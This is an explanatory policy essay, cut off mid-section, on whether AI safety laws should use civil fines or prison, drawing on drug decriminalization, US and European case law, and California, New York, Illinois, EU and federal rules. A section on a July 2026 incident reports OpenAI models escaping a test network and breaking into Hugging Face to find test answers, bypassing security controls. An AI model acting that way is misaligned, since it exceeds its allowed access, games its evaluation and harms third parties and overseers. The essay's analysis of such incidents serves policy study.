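# Civil or criminal penalties for breaking AI safety rules: what drug and sex-work decriminalization shows about deterrence, enforcement and stigma

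## What separates a civil penalty from a criminal one

A civil penalty is money the state can collect from a person or company for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty follows a conviction and can include prison. Legislatures are now choosing between the two for artificial intelligence. The AI safety laws passed so far impose duties such as safety reporting on companies that train the most capable models, and enforce those duties with civil fines. Some bills from 2026 would add prison sentences.

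It is hard to tell whether fines alone deter such companies, because the AI laws are too new to have much of a record. Older evidence comes from two sources. Some governments that had made drug possession or sex work a crime later kept it unlawful but punished it only with a fine. Regulators have also fined companies for decades, sometimes with the threat of prosecution and sometimes without it.

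### Decriminalization and its neighbours

People often say "decriminalized" when they mean "legal". In *Depenalization, diversion and decriminalization*, Stevens, Hughes and colleagues (2022) reviewed how nine countries avoid prosecuting simple drug possession, and their classification distinguishes between the two.

Depenalization leaves the crime on the statute book, but the authorities use the criminal penalty less or stop using it. The Dutch policy of tolerating possession for personal use is the standard example. Officials can make or undo such a change without a vote in parliament.

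Diversion steers people away from criminal penalties and towards treatment, education or social services, as Law Enforcement Assisted Diversion schemes do in the United States. It can rest on a statute or just on police practice.

Decriminalization changes the law to remove the criminal penalty, but the act remains unlawful and may still draw a fine. In the Czech Republic, possessing a small amount of a drug for personal use brings a civil fine, much like a traffic ticket. Portugal instead directs people towards health or social support, and Stevens and colleagues classify Germany as imposing no sanction. Of the three, the Czech arrangement is the closest to an AI safety law, since both impose a fine for an unlawful act that is not a crime.

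Legalization makes the act lawful, usually under regulation. Canada legalized recreational cannabis in 2018. The Scottish Government's *International approaches to drug law reform* describes the resulting regulated market, which has government or licensed private shops, a minimum age of at least 18 and a possession limit of 30 grams. Unlike a Czech who pays a possession fine, a Canadian who buys cannabis in such a shop has broken no rule.

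### How the two kinds of case differ

The table gives the usual position in the United States. Individual statutes depart from it.

| | Civil penalty case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | A regulator, or a government lawyer such as a state attorney general | A public prosecutor |
| Burden of proof | The government must show that a violation is more likely than not | The government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
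| Mental state | Often irrelevant: the violation itself is enough | Usually intent, knowledge or recklessness |
| Jury | Sometimes | Yes, for all but petty offences |
| Defence rights | Notice, a hearing and some route to a court | Also a free lawyer for poor defendants facing prison, and protection against a second prosecution |
| Heaviest outcome | A fine, or a ban from an industry | Prison, for individuals |
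| Record left behind | A regulator's order, often public | A criminal conviction |

Mental state probably matters more in practice than the burden of proof. A prosecutor who has to show that a particular executive knew a safety report was late, and meant it to be, has a harder case than a regulator who has to show only that it arrived late.

Several of the criminal protections also matter little to a large company, which can pay for its own lawyers, cannot go to prison, and cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination in US courts. A criminal fine and a civil fine of the same size therefore differ for the company mainly in how hard they are to impose and in how a conviction affects its business afterwards, but civil and criminal penalties differ much more for the people who run it.

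### The American test: mostly the label

US courts give legislatures a good deal of freedom to label a penalty "civil", but the label does not settle everything. If it did, a legislature could punish people severely without the safeguards of a criminal trial just by calling the penalty civil.

The leading case began in 1989, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, accused John Hudson and two colleagues at two banks in western Oklahoma of arranging loans to third parties that were really loans to Hudson. The agency said the loans cost the banks almost $900,000 and contributed to their failure. It sought penalties of $100,000 from Hudson and $50,000 from each of the others, then settled for $16,500, $15,000 and $12,500. Each man also promised to stay out of banking unless regulators gave permission. Nearly three years later, federal prosecutors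 indicted all three over the same loans. The bankers argued that they were being punished twice for one offence, which the Double Jeopardy Clause of the US Constitution forbids.

In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the US Supreme Court ruled against the defendants, using a two-step test for whether a penalty is civil or criminal. A court first determines what the legislature intended, judging by the penalty's label and whether an agency can impose it. If the legislature intended a civil penalty, the court treats it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that its purpose or effect is punitive enough to override that intention.

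For the second step, judges use seven factors that the US Supreme Court set out in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), a case about laws that stripped citizenship from people who stayed abroad in wartime to avoid military service. Judges consider whether the penalty restrains the person, whether it has historically been treated as punishment, and whether it depends on a guilty state of mind. They also consider whether it serves retribution and deterrence, whether the conduct is already a crime, whether the penalty has some other purpose, and whether it is excessive for that purpose. No single factor decides the case. The Court struck down the citizenship laws because they were "essentially penal" but lacked the safeguards of a criminal trial. The bankers' penalties easily qualified as civil. The Court reasoned that a ban from banking is nothing like imprisonment, and that the agency could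 impose both the ban and the fines without proving that anyone had acted wilfully.

The most relevant part of *Hudson* is its treatment of deterrence. Eight years earlier, in *United States v. Halper*, the Court had considered the case of Irwin Halper, who inflated 65 Medicare claims by $9 each. After his criminal conviction, he faced a civil penalty of $130,000 for a fraud worth less than $600. The Court held that a sanction so far out of proportion to the loss could only be meant to punish or deter, and so counted as a second punishment. In *Hudson*, it called that approach unworkable because all civil penalties deter to some degree, so a rule that spared only purely compensatory sanctions would bring every civil penalty under the Double Jeopardy Clause. American law therefore assumes that civil fines deter, and courts have never had to measure how much.

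In *Hudson v. United States*, Breyer (1997) accepted the factors but thought "the clearest proof" was too high a standard. In January 2026, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026) that restitution under a federal victims' law is criminal punishment, because Congress had called the payment a penalty for an offence, only a convicted defendant could owe it, a judge ordered it at sentencing, and failure to pay could lead to prison. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed but objected that the Court's tests depend largely on the legislature's label. In 1798, he argued, "punishment" for a "crime" would have meant any coercive penalty for a public wrong, which would include many laws that are called civil today. His view of punishment is not the law, but his description of how the tests work is hard to fault.

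### Juries and agency fines

The civil label matters less in deciding whether a jury must find the facts. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trial in federal civil suits of the kind that common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of investment markets, could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its in-house judges. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) summarizes the Court's reasoning that civil penalties are a remedy for courts of law, where juries sit, because they exist to punish wrongdoers rather than to restore what someone lost. A fine can therefore be punitive enough to require a jury without counting as criminal punishment under the rule against double jeopardy.

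*Jarkesy* put many other agencies' powers in doubt. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, counted more than 200 statutes that might be at risk. On 4 June 2026 the Court limited the ruling's effect in a case about the Federal Communications Commission, which had ordered phone companies to pay penalties for their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million from AT&T and $47 million from Verizon. The justices upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the orders are not binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Department of Justice sues and wins at a fresh trial, with a jury available. Until then no interest accrues, and the agency may not hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

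This leaves Congress a safe way to write agency fines into a federal AI law, though the fines would be less certain. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait to see whether the government sues, and the Department of Justice may decide that a case is not worth its time. State AI laws differ because the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts and each state has its own rules on civil juries.

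### The European test: mostly the substance

European judges give the label far less weight. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial and gives anyone facing a criminal charge extra rights, including the presumption of innocence, time to prepare a defence, the chance to question witnesses and a free interpreter. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a charge is criminal using three criteria from *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about military discipline: the classification of the offence in national law, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the penalty that the person risked. A national classification of "criminal" is decisive, but a charge classified as "civil" or "administrative" can still count as criminal because of the nature of the offence alone or the severity of the penalty alone.

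A case over a very small fine tested this against decriminalization. In January 1978 Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish car worker living in West Germany, drove into a parked car. Careless driving like his had been a petty crime, punishable by a fine or jail, until a 1968 law made it a "regulatory offence". A local authority now imposed the fine, normally between 5 and 1,000 marks. Police could not arrest anyone for the offence, and it stayed off the criminal record, though larger fines went on a traffic register. A court could still detain someone for up to six weeks to force payment, unless the person had shown that he could not pay.

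Öztürk's fine was 60 marks. He objected, had a court hearing with an interpreter, and withdrew the objection. He then received a bill that included 63.90 marks for the interpreter. Germany stopped charging defendants for interpreters in 1980, but only in criminal cases.

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), by thirteen votes to five, that the offence was still criminal for the purposes of Article 6. The reform had changed the procedure and the range of penalties, but not the traffic rule that Öztürk broke. That rule applied to every road user, and the fine was meant to punish and deter. (In *Hudson*, thirteen years later, a deterrent purpose counted for very little.) Germany could leave minor offences to administrators, as long as the accused could challenge the decision in a court with Article 6's protections.

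Later judgments extended this reasoning to business regulation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) lists tax surcharges and penalties from competition and financial authorities among the sanctions that can count as criminal, although the fair-trial guarantees need not apply to them with full force. Disciplinary penalties within a single profession, such as law, have generally not counted as criminal. A large European fine on an AI developer probably would under Article 6, even though AI safety rules apply to a small group, because many banking rules do too.

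That would not protect the developer from prosecution as well. In July 2026 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Jesus Pinhal v. Portugal* (2026), considered a former bank executive who had faced criminal charges and two sets of administrative proceedings over the same scheme to prop up his bank's share price. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer's *European Court of Human Rights Refines Ne Bis in Idem Principle* (2026), he received a suspended two-year prison sentence and an administrative fine of €480,000. The judges classed all three proceedings as criminal but found, by fifteen votes to two, that he had not been punished twice, because the authorities had coordinated the proceedings and the total punishment was proportionate. The Oklahoma bankers also lost, but because their earlier penalties were classed as civil. On both continents, a government can fine a developer first and prosecute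 it later if the same conduct also breaks a criminal law.

### What a penalty does to behaviour

In research on deterrence, certainty is how likely a violator is to be punished, and severity is how heavy the punishment is. General deterrence is the effect of a penalty on people or firms that have not received it. Stigma is the loss of standing, work or business, beyond the penalty itself, that follows when others learn of a violation.

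The chance of being prosecuted for a drug offence can be very low. The Scottish Government reports an estimate that Australia has about 90,000 drug prosecutions a year for some 2.68 billion offences, or roughly one for every 30,000. The estimate counts each pill or pipe as a separate offence, so a regular user's risk over a year is much higher. Even so, a long maximum sentence may do little to deter someone who has broken the law hundreds of times without meeting a police officer.

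Replacing a criminal penalty with a civil one makes punishment less severe, at least for individuals, and probably reduces stigma. But it may also make punishment more certain, because a civil case is cheaper to bring and easier to prove. The net effect on behaviour can't be determined from the statute alone and has to be measured.

### Removing a crime and never creating one

Drug and sex-work decriminalization can teach us only so much about AI, because it removes an existing crime, and breaking most AI safety rules was never a crime. Legislatures created these rules with fines attached from the start.

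So the drug studies measure the effect of removing a criminal threat, while the open question in AI policy is what adding one would do. The two effects need not be equal and opposite. People who grew up when possession was a crime may still disapprove of it, and that disapproval could hold behaviour steady for years after the penalty has been reduced to a fine. A duty to file a safety report has no such history. If lingering disapproval explains much of the steady behaviour, the drug evidence will overstate how well fines would work on AI developers.

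AI developers are already subject to general criminal laws, such as those against fraud. Regulators imposed civil penalties over the Oklahoma loans for breaking lending rules. The indictment over the same loans alleged false bank entries and misuse of bank funds, which prosecutors could prove without showing that any loan exceeded a lending limit. Similarly, a developer that misses a reporting deadline may owe only a fine, but lying in the report may already be a crime under laws that aren't specific to AI.

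## Penalties in AI safety laws and bills, and how they have been used

Three American states and the European Union have passed AI safety laws backed by fines, but by December 2026 only California and the EU could have fined anyone. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

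The most detailed of the bills that would add prison is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), which combines daily fines with a criminal offense for the most serious violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes long prison sentences for building a banned kind of system, and a Tennessee bill would make it a felony to train certain chatbots. The table also includes two bills that failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

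| Law or bill | What triggers the penalty | Maximum penalty | Who enforces | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four failures | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | No |
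| Illinois SB 315 | Failures that include missing documents, unreported incidents and a missing audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of the Act's duties, or refusal to give information or access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | State attorney general | No |
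| FRONTIER Act (bill), ordinary duties | Failures in publishing, reporting, auditing and outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | Defying an order to suspend or restrict a model | $10 million per violation per day | US attorney general | Up to 10 years if wilful |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing or deploying a banned system, or evading the bill's pause | Dissolution of the company | A new federal agency, and prosecutors | Up to 20 years |
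| Tennessee SB 1493 (bill) | Knowingly training AI to behave in listed ways | Class A felony | State prosecutors | Yes |
| Canada's AIDA (lapsed) | For the gravest offences, knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that causes serious harm | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher | Federal prosecutors | Up to five years less a day |

### What California punishes

The fines in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about safety work, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the state attorney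 general, and not an injured person or a rival company, can sue for the fine.

A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it decides whether to release a model. The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which in these laws means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The developer writes the framework itself, so the fine turns the company's own promises into legal duties.

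This design is weak because the developer decides how much to promise. A company can be fined for breaking a commitment to pause work at a certain level of danger, but not for declining to make one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 gives companies a reason to remove firm commitments, but there is no evidence that it caused these changes, and competition could explain them just as well.

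Releasing a dangerous model is not one of the four failures. If a developer tests a model, finds that it could help someone build a weapon, publishes an honest summary of that finding, and releases the model under a framework that allows it, SB 53 gives the attorney general no ground for a fine over the release itself. In *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper similarly describes all three state laws as focused on transparency and reporting, with no substantive restrictions on development and deployment.

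SB 1047 would have gone further. It prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and it tied the fine to the cost of training. The first fine for a model trained with $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine AI governance schemes, notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision that none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept.

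In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS finds this pattern across the states, with the most burdensome proposals failing and bills that mirrored what companies were already doing becoming law. Such laws are easier to comply with, and a fine under them mostly punishes a company for falling below its own existing practice.

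### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied California's four violations almost word for word but tripled the maximum penalty for repeat violations. It also added a fine that officials can impose without going to court. A large developer must keep a current disclosure statement, with its owners and contact details, on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If it operates without one or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. That is trivial for such a company, but much easier to collect than a $1 million penalty that requires a lawsuit.

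The text from the New York State Legislature also exempts smaller companies from some penalties. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the $1 million fine for failing to report applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, miss a reporting deadline and face no fine under that clause.

Illinois adopted New York's penalty amounts and added a way to find violations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor describes each failure, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the attorney general. A developer can also be penalized for skipping the audit. Illinois and New York require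 an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If the certainty of a penalty matters as much as its severity, the audit may deter more violations than the extra $2 million for a repeat violation, since an attorney general can't fine a company for a breach that nobody outside it knows about.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the company's turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which SB 53's penalty clause does not require.

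The European Commission may also request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict access to it, or withdraw it, and may fine a developer that does not comply. CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, prefers to begin with dialogue. Under the AI Act, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting measures, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A long period without fines in Europe could therefore mean that developers are complying, that they are negotiating, or that nobody has investigated closely.

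### Fines first, prison last: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would bring most of these ideas into federal law. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

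All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework that meets minimum federal requirements and undergo an annual outside audit. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed organization to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. The assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not just whether the company kept its own promises.

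Failures in these ordinary duties cost up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation, so an incident report that arrives 30 days late could cost $30 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier, so the same delay in California would probably count as one violation, capped at $1 million. A large developer that operates without registering faces a separate fine of $10,000 a day.

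The government would have to sue to collect all of these fines, which avoids the problem with agency penalties in *Jarkesy*.

The heavier penalties depend on an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce decides that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The process runs as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the chance comes afterwards.
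2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

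Defying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. One continuing violation could therefore cost up to $450 million over the full 45 days of a provisional order. A person who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs someone else to, also commits a crime. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the daily civil maximum, so it adds little financial pressure on a company, but the people who give the instructions also face up to 10 years in prison.

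Making it a crime to violate an emergency order makes the offense easier to prove. Experts disagree about what makes a safety framework adequate, so it would be hard to show that an executive knew one was inadequate. An emergency order names the developer and the model, describes the restrictions and sets a timetable. Once an executive has read it, a prosecutor needs to prove little more than that the executive chose not to comply. Courts punish contempt in much the same way.

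The same feature will worry defence lawyers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, and a defendant in an enforcement case can't challenge the validity of a final order. So an executive could go to prison for defying an order that the Secretary should never have issued. The argument for the rule is that a company with a dangerous model shouldn't decide for itself whether the order is sound, and that the short time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken order. I find this persuasive for an order that lasts 45 days, but less so for one that the Secretary keeps renewing.

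The bill would also displace the state laws by barring states from imposing new duties on developers over frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill would displace. States would keep their generally applicable laws, which investigations of AI companies have mostly relied on so far.

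### Bills that put prison at the centre

Sanders and Casar's bill would begin by banning any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

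People who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fits the scale of harm the sponsors fear, but it is less useful as a guide to drafting. A nuclear weapon is fairly easy to define, whereas researchers disagree about whether a given model matches human performance "across a broad range", and a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. The sponsors do not say in their summary what a defendant would need to have known, which would matter a great deal to courts given the length of the sentences.

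Tennessee's SB 1493, which State Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025, has a mental-state requirement but is worded too broadly. It applies to developers who "knowingly train" AI to do certain things, some of them plainly harmful, such as encouraging suicide or homicide. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, points out that the list also includes simulating a human being, acting as a companion and providing emotional support. Read literally, the bill covers most chatbots on the market, including any with a voice mode.

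A Class A felony in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. The "knowingly" requirement protects few developers, because every company that trains a conversational model knows it is making something that talks like a person. According to the commentary, companies would have to withdraw widely used products or operate under threat of prosecution. Prosecutors might instead ignore most violations and choose a few targets, which would make punishment severe and unpredictable.

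Canada's AIDA relied mostly on civil and regulatory penalties and reserved prison for serious misconduct. It set fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, for companies that broke the ordinary rules for high-impact systems. The gravest offences were releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about whether it would, if the harm then happened, and releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. AIDA tied prison to harm and a guilty mind, whereas the FRONTIER Act ties it to disobedience. The Canadian approach is closer to ordinary criminal law, but it is little use against a catastrophe because it can only punish people after the damage.

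### The Hugging Face incident and the gap in SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and was running the models on an isolated network. They still reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

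Many people would expect a law about AI safety incidents to require a report of this one. KQED found that SB 53 did not. The law requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows California's wording, shows how narrow that category is. It contains four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Here nobody had taken OpenAI's weights.
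- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The break-in came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but there were no reported injuries.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it.

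Only the last item leaves much room for argument. KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. A state lawyer might reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI or escape from its network. But the state would still have to show both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to file a report.

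One argument for a narrow definition is that models misbehave often in testing, and a state office that received a report of every failed experiment might miss the serious incidents. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. But the injury requirement fits cyberattacks badly, because a model can break into a company, take its data and shut down its services without physically hurting anyone.

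The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, drops that requirement. It treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the July break-in would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Neither California's rules nor the federal bill guarantees that the public finds out about an incident. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the federal bill provides for confidential reports to the Commerce Department.

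OpenAI disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to, but only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September the company had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models, some of which had bypassed security controls. Companies may disclose for reasons such as fear of lawsuits or concern for their reputation, so the notices don't show that a legal duty is unnecessary. At the time of the July incident, KQED noted, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, though others may have had failures they did not disclose.

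### Investigations under other laws

State officials responded quickly, mostly with laws that predate frontier AI. In August the Iowa Attorney General's Office led a coalition of 15 states that wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity, and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could run them safely. The demand carried no fine, but if OpenAI ignored it, the company would find it harder to argue later that it had not known of the danger.

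Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), investigators want to know whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the 17-page document cites a single consumer protection statute and no federal, privacy or data breach law. The subpoena covers the Hugging Face intrusion and any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model.

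Consumer law fits this case poorly because it usually covers what a business does to its customers or tells them, and the immediate victim here was another company. Alabama would probably need to link the break-in to something OpenAI had said about safety, or to a danger to consumers in the state. But the statute already exists and lets the state demand documents.

California has its own formal investigation. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for further information (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In a statement that Duball quotes, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. SB 53 does not state that duty in those terms. Bonta could use other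 California laws, or he could use SB 53's fourth failure. If OpenAI's framework promised a level of containment that the company did not provide, OpenAI could be penalized for breaking that promise even though no incident report was due.

An earlier dispute shows how difficult that route could be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model with that rating, in case it acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

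OpenAI thus benefited from the ambiguous sentence it wrote. A court could read the framework against OpenAI, just as courts often read unclear contracts against whoever drafted them, but the Midas Project can't ask for that ruling because only the attorney general may sue.

Other investigations cover more than the July break-in. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. Duball also describes press reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, is widening an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. By early October these investigations had led to demands for documents, and no account of them reports a fine under SB 53. OpenAI and other companies had also accepted new, non-binding safety commitments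 from the White House.

The record is too short to judge deterrence. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the models broke into Hugging Face, and it did not require anyone to report the most prominent incident. If no fine follows, the reason may be the wording of the law more than reluctance to punish.

### What ordinary criminal law can reach

General criminal laws, including those against fraud, hacking and homicide, already apply to AI developers. The RAISE Act expressly leaves all other legal duties in place.

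The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to prove the state of mind that such laws usually require. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and led to an indictment or sanctions. But that statute punishes people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack inside a test, and nobody has shown that the staff meant the models to attack another company. Carelessness in building the test environment could support a civil claim without being a crime under the Act.

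On 21 April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died and six were injured. He alleged that ChatGPT's advice had helped the suspect plan the attack, and said he was considering criminal liability for the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). In a press release in the Alachua Chronicle's *Attorney General James Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said that a person in ChatGPT's position "would be facing charges for murder".

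An OpenAI spokeswoman told reporters that the shooting was a tragedy but that the company was not responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

A chatbot cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors need to show that someone in the company had a guilty mind. Someone who helps with a crime is normally an accomplice only if they meant to help, and possibly no one at OpenAI saw the conversations before the shooting. Prosecutors may be using the subpoena to look for evidence of that intent. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists demands for organizational charts from three dates showing the company's executives and managers, and for the names and roles of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Prosecutors also asked for its policies on threats of violence and on reporting possible crimes. They could at least use those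 records to work out who was responsible for deciding when to alert the police.

Uthmeier also filed a civil suit on 1 June, after the criminal inquiry had begun (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order could affect the company far more than a $1 million fine, and he could win it without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

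Criminal law is easier to apply when the output itself is illegal. Even so, California's first step against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, was a cease-and-desist letter. In January 2026, Attorney General Bonta ordered the company to stop the creation and distribution of sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) states that creating or distributing such images of children is a crime and that the company's practices also broke civil laws.

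In September, five months into his criminal investigation, Uthmeier proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he may not be sure Florida's homicide law already covers OpenAI, though it does not prove that the existing investigation will fail.

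## What deterrence theory predicts when prison is removed

AI safety laws have no enforcement record yet, but economists' simple model of when penalties deter can partly make up for that. In this model, a fine can deter as well as prison if it is large enough or likely enough. Most of the objections concern companies, where the person who breaks the rule seldom pays the fine.

### When a violation pays

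The model comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), in which the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and he saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind.

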